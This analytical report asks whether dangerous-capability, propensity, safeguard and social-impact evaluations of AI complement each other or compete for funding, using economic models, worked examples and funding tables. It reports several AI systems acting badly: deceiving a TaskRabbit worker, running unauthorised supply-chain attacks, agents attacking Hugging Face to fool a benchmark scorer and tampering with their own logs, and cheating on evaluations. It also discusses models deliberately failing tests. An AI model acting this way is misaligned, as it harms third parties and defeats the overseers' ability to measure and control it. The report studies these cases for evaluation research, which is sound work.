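# Do AI capability evaluations and other safety evaluations complement each other or compete for funding and attention?

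## What kinds of AI evaluation are there, and what would it mean for them to compete?

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what it causes in the world. Companies that build large AI models run these tests before releasing a model and publish many of the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that everyone from policymakers to ordinary users tends to rely on the published figures instead of running their own tests, and that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) to identify models that pose systemic risk.

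The term "AI evaluation" covers very different kinds of tests. One team tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Another checks whether it works equally well for different groups of people, and a third measures how much electricity it took to train. Each test takes money and skilled people, and many also need access to someone else's model. When one kind of testing grows quickly, the others may grow with it or be left with too little of these resources.

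### Four kinds of test

The usual starting point is the distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and nonprofits, recommended that developers find out both how far a model is capable of causing extreme harm and how far it has the propensity to do so. Extreme harm meant tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable upheaval in social and political order, which very few existing tests addressed. The paper called tests of propensity "alignment evaluations".

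The distinction has lasted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) still cites the 2023 formulation and adds that showing a system can do a task gives little evidence of when it will attempt that task unprompted.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something that could cause severe harm. On the philosophical account in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, so a refusal doesn't show that the capability is absent. Shevlane and colleagues therefore want testers to draw out hidden abilities through better prompts or fine-tuning (a short round of extra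 training). They list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. A model capable of self-proliferation could break out of the computer system it runs on, earn money, rent computing power and operate many other AI systems. ARC Evals, a nonprofit team that later became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for this capability before their wider release. During the GPT-4 test, the team had the model write messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and the messages were deceptive.

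Success on a capability test does not show how much a model would help someone cause harm. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a chatbot's ability to supply a protocol for a virology experiment does not show how easily a malicious person could have found the protocol elsewhere on the internet. Uplift studies try to measure how much the model helps by comparing how people do on a task with and without it.

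A propensity evaluation tests what a system tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it pursues goals that neither its developer nor its user supplied, or whether it resists being shut down. *PropensityBench* (2025) runs models as agents, which carry out tasks through tools, and records what they do when dangerous tools are available and they are under pressure to use them. It found that general capability was "largely decoupled" from safety under pressure, so smarter models were not inherently safer. If that result holds elsewhere, evaluators can't infer a model's propensities from its capability scores and have to test for them directly.

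That testing is hard to do well. Shevlane and colleagues expected it to be the most difficult part of their programme, since a model may say it has no objection to being shut down, which is almost no evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point in its title and describes current safety assessments as mostly questionnaire-based.

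A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and monitoring prevent misuse of a capability. Typically, a "red team" of testers tries to make the model provide something it should withhold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release. To catch such flaws before release, testers would disguise a forbidden request in many ways and count how often the model answers it.

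In the 2023 scheme this was part of alignment, because Shevlane and colleagues listed resistance to malicious users among the behaviours that an alignment evaluation should look for. There is a good reason to treat it separately. Much of the protection around a model may sit outside the model, in a second program that screens what goes in and what comes out, and a test of the model's own tendencies will not reveal whether that second program works. (The same paper recommends testing models both with and without such additions, so its authors saw the issue.)

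Social-impact evaluation is the oldest of the lot. When Shevlane and colleagues made their proposal, they described a toolbox that already measured gender and racial bias, toxic language, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text, and they asked the field to extend it. Reuel and colleagues divide social impact into seven areas:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
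- unequal performance across groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content

A privacy test, for example, checks whether a model might leak personal information that it memorised in training. Some of the other areas do not involve testing a model in the ordinary sense. Measuring carbon emissions requires a meter and a record of the hardware, and prompting a model will not reveal what a company paid the people who screened its training data. This work counts as "evaluation" only if the term includes measurement and disclosure.

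In this report, "other safety evaluations" means propensity, safeguard and social-impact evaluations, as distinct from dangerous-capability evaluations. They are a mixed group, linked only by the worry that they will lose funding and attention when dangerous-capability testing grows quickly.

### The objection to the word "dangerous"

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls the focus on testing for dangerous capabilities a mistake. He mainly argues that the phrase usually describes one use of an ordinary capability. A model that writes malware well is a model that programs well, and it could use the same skill to defend a network against attack. Having an ability is also weak evidence that it will be used. Most adults could do a great deal of harm if they chose, but social norms and incentives keep most of them from doing it. Burden would rather have testers look for the circumstances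 and incentives that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour.

He also gives a counter-example in the other direction. Suppose an AI system provides free, high-quality healthcare but is unable or unwilling to treat patients of a certain race or gender, or the quality of its care drops sharply under certain conditions. People would get hurt, and a search for dangerous capabilities would miss the problem because the harm comes from lacking a good capability where someone needs it.

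Shevlane and colleagues had already conceded some of Burden's criticism in their 2023 paper. They paired capability tests with alignment tests because ability alone does not settle what a model will do. Their rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. This is a deliberate worst case, which suits a product whose maker cannot vouch for every user. Knowing that a model programs well also does not establish whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a real system, so someone has to test it on that task. Burden is therefore right about the concepts, but that gives little reason to stop running the tests.

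The healthcare case is harder to answer. Shevlane and colleagues explicitly excluded risks from incompetent models because existing kinds of evaluation would be the most relevant ones there. That division of labour is reasonable, but it works only as long as someone keeps funding the existing kinds. Burden worries that "Evals", the fashionable short name for fault-finding tests, will become synonymous with evaluation in general. He says his objection to the label is more than "linguistic pedantry", since the way people frame capabilities affects which ones get the most attention from researchers.

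At least one paper uses the general term in the narrow sense. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses "safety evaluations" to mean only tests for dangerous capabilities. That category contains 9 of the 80 papers on safe AI development it found from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It puts work on power-seeking tendencies, which is much closer to propensity, in a separate category with 3 papers. Reuel and colleagues narrowed their data in the opposite direction, leaving out joint test reports by developers and outside bodies such as METR because those reports deal with subjects such as biosecurity. Both choices are legitimate and openly stated, but the two papers count different things, so comparing their totals would not show which kind of testing is winning.

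### Who tests, and what they disagree about

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished three ways test results can inform decisions about a model. The developer can test its own model, with the advantage of full access and knowledge of how it works. It can give outside researchers access, probably through an API, which lets them send requests to the model without having a copy of it. Or an independent auditor can test the model to judge whether it is safe to deploy. In 2023 they described the supply of auditors as under-developed.

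More kinds of organization now evaluate AI models. A third-party evaluator, meaning a body that tests a model it did not develop, may be a nonprofit such as METR, a company, a university group or a government institute. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Apollo Research is another established tester, and large developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have their own red teams. Social-impact testing involves a partly different group of people. The Reuel paper came from a coalition whose members work at Stanford University, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and many other universities. Outsiders cannot do all of this work, however, because only the developer can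 report authoritatively on its costs, infrastructure, data sources and moderation workers.

People who worry about catastrophe disagree among themselves about which evaluations should get more staff and money. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* notes that capability assessments have historically been the main focus of safety assessment, and some people in the field would put the next researcher or million dollars into evaluating propensities and safeguards instead. People who worry about catastrophe also disagree with people who put present harms first, such as discrimination, leaked personal data and badly treated workers. Some who put present harms first make the distraction claim, that concern about catastrophic AI risk reduces concern about, or resources for, harms that are already happening.

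The two disputes can have different outcomes. A funder might move money from capability tests to propensity tests, which would please one side of the dispute about catastrophe, but none of that money would reach anyone who measures bias. "Other safety evaluations" can gain as a group while one kind loses, so it matters which kind a given piece of evidence concerns.

### Three ways in which two kinds of test can be connected

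People who say that evaluations "complement each other" or "compete" may mean that two kinds of test make each other's results more valuable, that they share costs, or that they draw on the same budget. These relations are separate, and all three can hold at once.

Economists have an exact definition for the relation between values. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, an essay on why the practices of Japanese firms worked so well together, call activities complements if doing more of some raises the returns to doing more of the rest. They credit the idea to the economist Edgeworth. To apply it to testing, let c be the amount of dangerous-capability testing, s the amount of other safety testing, and V(c, s) the total value of what the tests achieve. The two kinds are complements in value if an extra unit of s adds more to V when c is larger. In calculus this means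 that the cross-derivative is positive:

∂²V/∂c∂s > 0

Milgrom and Roberts also give a form of the idea that needs no calculus and works for all-or-nothing choices. As an invented example, suppose that a capability test alone is worth 10, a safeguard test alone is worth 5, and the pair is worth 25. The safeguard test adds 5 by itself and 15 alongside the capability test, while the capability test adds 10 by itself and 20 alongside the safeguard test. Each test therefore raises the value of the other by 10. Complementarity in this sense is always symmetric, so anyone who argues that capability tests make safeguard tests more valuable must also accept that safeguard tests make capability tests more valuable.

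The definition is stricter than everyday use, so two kinds of evaluation can both be useful without being complements. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) predicted how twelve models would perform on six realistic benchmarks, first from measured capabilities alone and then with measured propensities added. The predictions were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Adding propensities improved the score by 0.019 on data unlike the predictor's training data, a small but statistically significant gain. On familiar data the gain was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from chance. Propensity measurements can therefore add information that capability measurements leave out. To tell whether the two are complements, we would also need to know how much propensities improve predictions when there are no capability measurements, which this comparison cannot show.

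A shared cost is a one-time expense that serves several kinds of evaluation, such as test software or an access agreement with a developer. Sharing it saves money whatever the results are worth. Suppose test software costs 40 and each of two kinds of evaluation costs a further 20 to run. Two programmes that build their own software separately cost 60 each, or 120 in total, while a joint programme costs 40 + 20 + 20 = 80. Once the software exists for one kind of evaluation, adding the other costs 20 instead of 60, so growth in one kind makes the other cheaper.

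Sharing software saves money only to the extent that the software fits both jobs. If the second kind of test can reuse half of it and has to rebuild the other half, the joint programme costs 100 and the saving falls from 40 to 20. Software for running agents through dangerous tasks may well be useful for a propensity test, but it will be of very little use for a survey of content moderators.

Milgrom and Roberts distinguish how activities affect each other's returns from whether the available options force a choice between them. Ordinary talk about "synergy" confuses the two. A fixed budget forces a choice. If a laboratory has 100 to spend, it can put 60 into capability tests and 40 into other safety evaluations, or the reverse. It cannot put 60 into both, however valuable that combination would be, because it would cost 120.

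Two kinds of evaluation can make each other more valuable and still compete for money. A simple example is V = c × s, where V is total value, c is spending on capability evaluations and s is spending on other safety evaluations. An extra unit of either kind is then worth more the more there is of the other. With a budget of 100, an even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. Shifting 15 from the other safety evaluations to capability evaluations lowers the value to 65 × 35 = 2,275. If the two kinds had no effect on each other's value, so that V = c + s, the same shift would make no difference, since both splits add up to 100. In this example, complementarity makes an uneven split more harmful without reducing the competition for money.

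Kinds of AI evaluation that complement each other can still compete for a fixed budget. Milgrom and Roberts show that when activities are complements, the best levels of all of them tend to rise and fall together, so a change that favours one leads to increases in the rest. But their result assumes that raising one activity never prevents anyone from raising another, and this assumption fails when the budget is fixed. Anyone who uses the result to argue that more spending on one kind of evaluation will lead to more spending on the others must also assume that the budget grows.

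### Crowding out, and the comparison that decides it

One kind of evaluation crowds out another when its growth leaves the other with less than it would otherwise have had. The term comes from public finance, where the standard case is a government grant to a charity. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) explains that if donors care only about how much the charity can spend, a grant paid for by their taxes replaces their own giving dollar for dollar. Real donors have other motives, so the actual drop in giving has to be measured. In a study of more than 8,000 American charities, Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that private donations fell by about three quarters of the value of the grants, and that 70 percent of this fall occurred because the charities cut back on fundraising once they had the grant. Other studies found the opposite effect,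 which economists call crowding in. Grants from the UK's National Lottery raised the total income of the charities that won them, most clearly among the smaller ones.

Those studies concern two sources of money for one cause, whereas the worry about AI evaluation is usually that two causes compete for one source. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, studied this kind of competition using deadly tornadoes in the United States, which create a sudden, unplanned need. Among households in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, donations rose by about $2 million for each death, and the researchers detected no loss to charities located in those areas, so the new need increased total giving. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found less encouraging results after foreign disasters.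 In the six weeks after a disaster, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent and political donations fell by 18.8 percent. Deryugina and Marx quote a review that calls the wider evidence "decidedly mixed".

Household giving is an imperfect guide to AI testing, where much of the money may come from companies' own budgets, a few philanthropic funders and governments. But in both cases, nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a budget is fixed, because a new cause only sometimes brings in new money.

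Even when the total budget grows, it may not grow enough to make up for other safety evaluations' smaller share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these evaluations get half of a budget of 100. New demand for dangerous-capability tests then enlarges the budget, but most of the new money goes to those tests, and the other evaluations' share falls to 35 percent.

| Case | Total budget | Share of other safety evaluations | Amount they receive |
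|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new demand | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Large increase | 160 | 35% | 56 |
| Small increase | 130 | 35% | 45.5 |
| Break-even | about 143 | 35% | 50 |

If the total is 160, the other evaluations gain 6, even though their share has fallen by almost a third. If the total is 130, they lose 4.5, even though total funding has grown. They break even at a total of about 143, which is the old amount divided by the new share (50 / 0.35). One advocate could complain about the falling share while another celebrates the rising total, both describing the same year.

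The table is flawed because it compares each outcome with the past. Crowding out means that a kind of evaluation gets less funding or attention than it would otherwise have had, and last year's figure can be a poor estimate of that. Andreoni warns that after a natural disaster, when the government and private donors both give more to the Red Cross, it can look as if one had attracted the other, although the disaster caused both increases. Similarly, budgets for capability tests and safeguard tests might both jump the year after a frightening AI incident without either having helped the other.

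Economists get around this by finding a comparison group. Deryugina and Marx compared places that had a deadly tornado nearby with places that did not. The lottery study, by Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith, compared charities that won a grant with charities that applied and lost, including cases where the charity with the slightly worse score got the money. A similar study for AI would compare testing groups that won grants to build capability tests with groups that applied for similar grants and lost, and track what happened afterwards to the other tests each group ran. The same reasoning applies to funding decisions. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore what AI companies are likely to do anyway may waste money duplicating it.

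In the invented budget, whether the other safety evaluations gained or lost depends on what they would have received without the surge of interest in dangerous capabilities, so neither a falling share nor a rising total is enough to tell. Suppose the budget would have reached 120 anyway, with the old half-and-half split. The other safety evaluations would then have received 60, so the 56 they received in the good case is a loss of 4, even though it is more than they had before. If funders had instead been about to cut the budget to 80, half of that would have been 40, and the disappointing 45.5 would be a gain of 5.5.

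## Does finding a dangerous capability make other tests more necessary?

The argument for yes starts with the safety case, which a developer has to make before releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, and the simplest version is that the model is too weak to cause serious harm. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it hardly matters whether its filters fail, so the developer needs little beyond capability tests.

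*Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument and puts it first in a sequence. Once a model is strong enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer can make a control argument, that the measures around the model would prevent one. The next is a trustworthiness argument, that the model behaves well even though it could do great harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also describes a deference argument, that other AI systems have verified that the model will not cause serious harm.

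Capability tests can't support a control argument or a trustworthiness argument. A control argument needs safeguard evaluations, including tests in which the model tries to get around the safety measures. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats these tests as a separate category. A trustworthiness argument needs propensity evaluations. So when testers find a dangerous capability, the developer can no longer use the argument that capability tests could support and has to rely on arguments that need other evidence.

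*Safety cases for frontier AI* predicted that early safety cases would rely on showing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, but would not be able to do so for long. It warned that the other arguments lacked well-established methods and had not been stress-tested in the real world, and that the stakes would be higher by the time developers needed them.

AISI's publications have followed roughly this order. It published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks in November 2024, an example safety case based on safeguards in May 2025, and investigations of unsanctioned behaviour in 2026. This sequence is only suggestive, since AISI was already testing safeguards in May 2024.

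The inability argument no longer holds for some cyberattacks. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

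These results do not show how much damage either model would do in real use. AISI had disabled the safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended. The researchers list safeguards, monitoring and an active security team among the barriers between the tested ability and a real attack. How well those barriers work is the most important question now that the models have shown this ability, but Zero Energy was not built to answer it.

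### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the need for a safeguard test can grow. Let p be the chance that a model can do a harmful task, and f the chance that its safeguards fail to stop it. The risk per attempt is then:

risk = p × f

Suppose the developer has measured p but has never tested the safeguards, and knows only that f lies somewhere between 0.01 and 0.5.

| Chance that the model can do the task | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk | Gap |
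|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.3 | 0.294 |

A precise safeguard test would remove the uncertainty about either model's risk, but that uncertainty is thirty times as large for the capable model. The test is also more likely to change a decision about the capable model. A developer willing to accept a risk of 0.01 per attempt can release the weak model without testing its safeguards, because its risk is acceptable even in the worst case. The capable model's true risk could be well below 0.01 or thirty times that.

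The factor of thirty is 0.6 divided by 0.02. This assumes that the developer knows p exactly and knows equally little about both models' safeguards, that each success does the same harm, and that attackers try equally often. Multiplying the two chances also assumes that safeguards fail as often on tasks the model can do as on tasks it can't.

The capable model's gap is probably larger than the weak model's, but the factor of thirty depends heavily on the assumptions. A developer will probably put better safeguards on a capable model. If it knew that f was between 0.01 and 0.05 for that model, the gap would be 0.024, only about two and a half times the weak model's. The capable model's gap would be the smaller one if the developer already knew f to within about 0.016, but it could hardly know that without having tested the safeguards. Attackers also have more reason to try a capable model,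 which would widen the gap.

By the same arithmetic, the gap closes as p approaches zero, so a clear finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability makes it less necessary to test safeguards against the related harm. Capability testing and capability findings can therefore have different effects on the demand for other tests.

Suppose a developer has ten models, five with p at 0.02 and five with p at 0.6, and can't tell them apart without a capability test. If each 0.01 of uncertainty removed is worth $10,000, a safeguard test is worth $9,800 on a weak model, $294,000 on a capable one and about $152,000 on a model picked at random. If the test costs $100,000 per model, a developer without capability results should run it on all ten models, while one with results should run it only on the five capable ones. If it costs $200,000, the developer without results shouldn't run it on any model,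 but the one with results should still run it on the five capable ones.

Capability testing therefore halves the number of safeguard tests when those tests are cheap and raises it from zero to five when they are expensive. At either price, a developer that has the capability results runs more safeguard tests if more of the models turn out to be capable. Advocates who expect capability testing to create demand for safeguard testing are relying on models becoming more dangerous.

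### How hard it is to show inability

Skipping the safeguard test makes sense only if the finding that the model lacks the dangerous capability is sound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that capability tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. A model may fail a test only because the testers used a poor prompt or the wrong tools.

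Their best evidence is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of one common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), and the figure rose to 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several. If p goes from 0.05 to 0.71 in the worked example, the uncertainty about safeguards grows fourteenfold, even though the model is the same. A developer who skips safeguard tests because of a low score is assuming that nobody will find a better way to use the model.

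For misuse, that bet can be reasonable in principle. The developer only has to know what attackers could get out of the model, and its testers can use versions without safety training or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept this but think current tests fall well short. Testers also lose their advantage if someone steals the model or the developer releases it openly.

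The bet looks worse when the danger comes from the model itself. A misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, might recognise a test and deliberately fail it. Extra training can sometimes bring out the hidden ability, but only where humans can supply examples, and they can't supply examples of an attack that nobody has thought of. An inability argument for such a model assumes that the model isn't hiding anything, so it already depends on the model's propensities. Propensity tests are therefore useful even before anyone has found a dangerous capability, earlier than the sequence from inability to trustworthiness suggests.

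Barnett and Thiergart think propensity tests can't yet show that a model is trustworthy. One early method is a honeypot, a situation in which the model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. A model that does harm has revealed a problem, but one that behaves well may be safe or may have recognized the test. If they are right, a dangerous capability creates a need for assurance that existing propensity tests can't meet, no matter how many a developer runs. Tests that can only reveal problems are still worth running when there are problems to find, as there were in 2026.

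### Results with the safeguards off and on

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, want developers to report dangerous-capability results from both before and after they add safeguards. Without the earlier results, nobody can tell whether a model that looks harmless has excellent safeguards or just lacks dangerous capabilities that the next version might have. The later results are needed to tell whether the safeguards work.

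They tried the approach on four models that are now long out of date. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger the safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
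|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

A knowledge test alone wouldn't distinguish GPT-4o from o1. Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 look similar on refusals alone, but far more depends on o1's refusals because o1 knows more. Bowen and colleagues flagged GPT-4o as a serious concern because it scored above 60 percent on knowledge and above 20 percent on compliance. They admit these cut-offs are arbitrary, and answering chemistry questions is very different from making a weapon, so the table illustrates a method and isn't a safety rating.

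The method fits some current releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In the worked example, the two products would have the same value of p but different values of f. One set of capability tests could serve both, but each product would need its own safeguard tests.

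A capability comparison can also reduce the need for other safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This reasoning resembles the inability argument but uses an existing product as the standard. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties, which it could not have learned from a capability score.

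The two sorts of test merge for one kind of safeguard, in which a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Evaluators test this safeguard by checking whether the capability is missing, then checking again after someone has tried to restore it. AISI assessed such filtering for openly published protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

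### Behaviour once the capability is there

OpenAI concluded in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met its "critical" threshold for cyber capability. In *Path to Astra*, its account of that decision, OpenAI said it then had to guard against both malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised action by itself. The finding therefore created work for safeguard testers and propensity testers.

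AISI tested Astra for unauthorised action before its public release. It gave the model a security task in a simulation and watched for supply-chain attacks on targets outside the task's scope. Supply-chain attacks target software that other people's systems rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an out-of-scope attack of this kind in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI then rewrote the instructions to specify what was in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other targets.

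The completion rate for these unrequested attacks reflects both propensity and skill, because a model completes an attack only if it tries and is able to finish. Part of the increase from 6.3 to 29.2 percent could therefore come from greater skill. To separate the two, an evaluator would need to know how often each model succeeds when asked to attack. AISI also saw Astra carry out more unsanctioned activity of other kinds, including deceiving developers, which makes it less likely that skill explains the whole increase.

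AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (programs designed to block this activity) switched off, so 29.2 percent is not an estimate for the public product. Astra also often noted in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's paper on the tests, acknowledges that this may explain part of the increase. But Astra frequently attacked even when it expressed substantial uncertainty about whether the targets were real. That would make it hard to argue that Astra is trustworthy, whatever the rate is outside a simulation.

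AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to stop this behaviour, and that sandboxing (running the model in a sealed-off environment) and monitoring may also be necessary. It warned that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. If so, f rises with p, and the worked example understates the risk from the capable model.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In realistic browsing and workplace settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as circumventing controls. OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of results can be true, since a model may act safely in office tasks but take reckless actions in a hacking exercise. If so, a good result in one setting can't justify release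 in another, and a model that can do harm in many settings needs propensity tests in many settings.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 started as a capability test. OpenAI was running many agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face's systems. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

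A hacking score would have shown that the agents could carry out such an attack. METR also read their recorded reasoning, with help from other AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway, partly because they expected it to help the group and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that were active before the attack and had been in contact for at least four hours quickly took part. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent tampered with them on a small scale.

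This is strong evidence about what those agents did in that setting, but it provides little evidence about anything broader. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded three questions from the investigation: how effective the safeguards were, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A safety case for a similar model would need to answer all three. The investigation took three researchers six days on OpenAI's premises and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. At that price, evaluators could easily be unable to pay for a behaviour test even when one is needed.

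The incident also shows why capability testers need information about behaviour. If an agent tries to fool the scorer, its score may no longer measure hacking ability. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. One of its routine cyber tests also led to an incident in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, behaviour that AISI called "possible, sustained, and new". An evaluator who ignores how agents tend to behave now risks getting the capability result wrong, and may cause harm while measuring it. Each kind of evaluation therefore makes the other more valuable, as the definition of complements requires.

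### Bias, privacy and environmental cost

Almost none of this applies to social-impact evaluation. A laboratory that discovers its model can break into a hardened network has learned nothing about how much electricity the training used, what it paid its content moderators, or whether the model gives worse medical answers to some groups of people. The discovery also gives it no new reason to find out. In the worked example, p and f would not appear in the calculation of those harms, so changing p would not change the value of measuring them.

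There are a few exceptions. A model that can hack can use that ability to violate privacy. Help Net Security's article on Astra, for example, mentions an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. But this risk calls for another propensity or safeguard test, which would not reveal whether a model repeats personal details from its training data.

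Safeguards against a dangerous capability can create a need for bias tests. OpenAI trained Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk. Testers would then need to check whether the flagging falls more heavily on some nationalities or on people who write in certain languages. A developer with a weak model would not need this test, because it would have no reason to flag anyone. The test covers only a small part of what people who prioritize present harms want measured.

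In Burden's example of a healthcare system that fails some patients, finding a weakness rather than a dangerous capability makes further testing more urgent.

The argument from inability is therefore a good answer to people who worry about catastrophe and disagree over whether to test capabilities or behaviour and safeguards, but it offers very little to someone worried about discrimination. *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, a blog post by harrymayne1, describes how this gap could extend to funding. He argues that evidence of a capability adds a threat to the list, measurements of propensity help show how severe it is, and money and researchers then go to the worst threats. He expects alarming demonstrations to bring in more resources than they misdirect. But he thinks the new resources mostly go to the threat demonstrated, and that demonstrations of scheming, in which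 a model covertly works against its developers, are unlikely to bring more money to work on societal impacts. He gives no figures, so this remains a plausible opinion until someone tracks where the money goes.

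## Do the different kinds of evaluation draw on the same money?

The different kinds of evaluation draw only partly on the same money, depending on who is paying. Most of the foundations known for funding work on bias, labour or privacy don't pay for dangerous-capability tests, so a grant for one kind of work seldom takes money from the other. A government institute has to divide a single budget between them. Developers who pay for tests can choose which ones to buy.

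| Recipient | Source of the money | Amount | Date | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and METR | The Audacious Project | About $38 million | October 2024 | Dangerous-capability tests |
| METR | Donors | $13.6 million in contributions | 2024 | Mainly capability tests |
| METR | Donors | About $71 million in commitments | Six months to August 2026 | Capability tests, tests of monitoring, risk assessments, incident investigations |
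| AISI | UK government | About £66 million a year | Annual budget, after a £240 million award in 2025 | Capability, propensity and safeguard tests, and other work |
| CAISI | US government | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Model testing and standards |
| Vals AI | Funding round | $40 million | August 2026 | Tests of industry-specific tasks |
| Applicants to a call for proposals | Open Philanthropy | $0.2 million to $5 million each | 2025 | Capability tests, and better access and tools |
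| FAR.AI and Apart Research | Founders Pledge | $500,000 and $200,000 | Before an August deadline under the EU's AI Act | Tests for manipulation |
| Work on AI and society | Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | $500 million over five years | October 2025 | Democracy, education, culture, labour and security |

Adding up these amounts would give a meaningless total. AISI donates to METR, so some of AISI's money would count twice, and some rows cover one year while others cover several.

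METR's two rows aren't comparable with each other either. The $71 million, from METR's *Updates*, is what donors committed in six months, and they may pay it out over several years. The $13.6 million, which CNBC (2026) took from METR's latest tax filing, is the total for one year's contributions. The two figures therefore don't show that METR's income has grown fivefold. If the $71 million has to last three years, it comes to about $24 million a year, which is less than double the 2024 figure. Over five years it would be $14.2 million a year, or hardly any growth, unless METR raised more in the meantime. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* erred by doubling the six-month figure to get $142 million a year, which assumes that donors will commit as much every six months.

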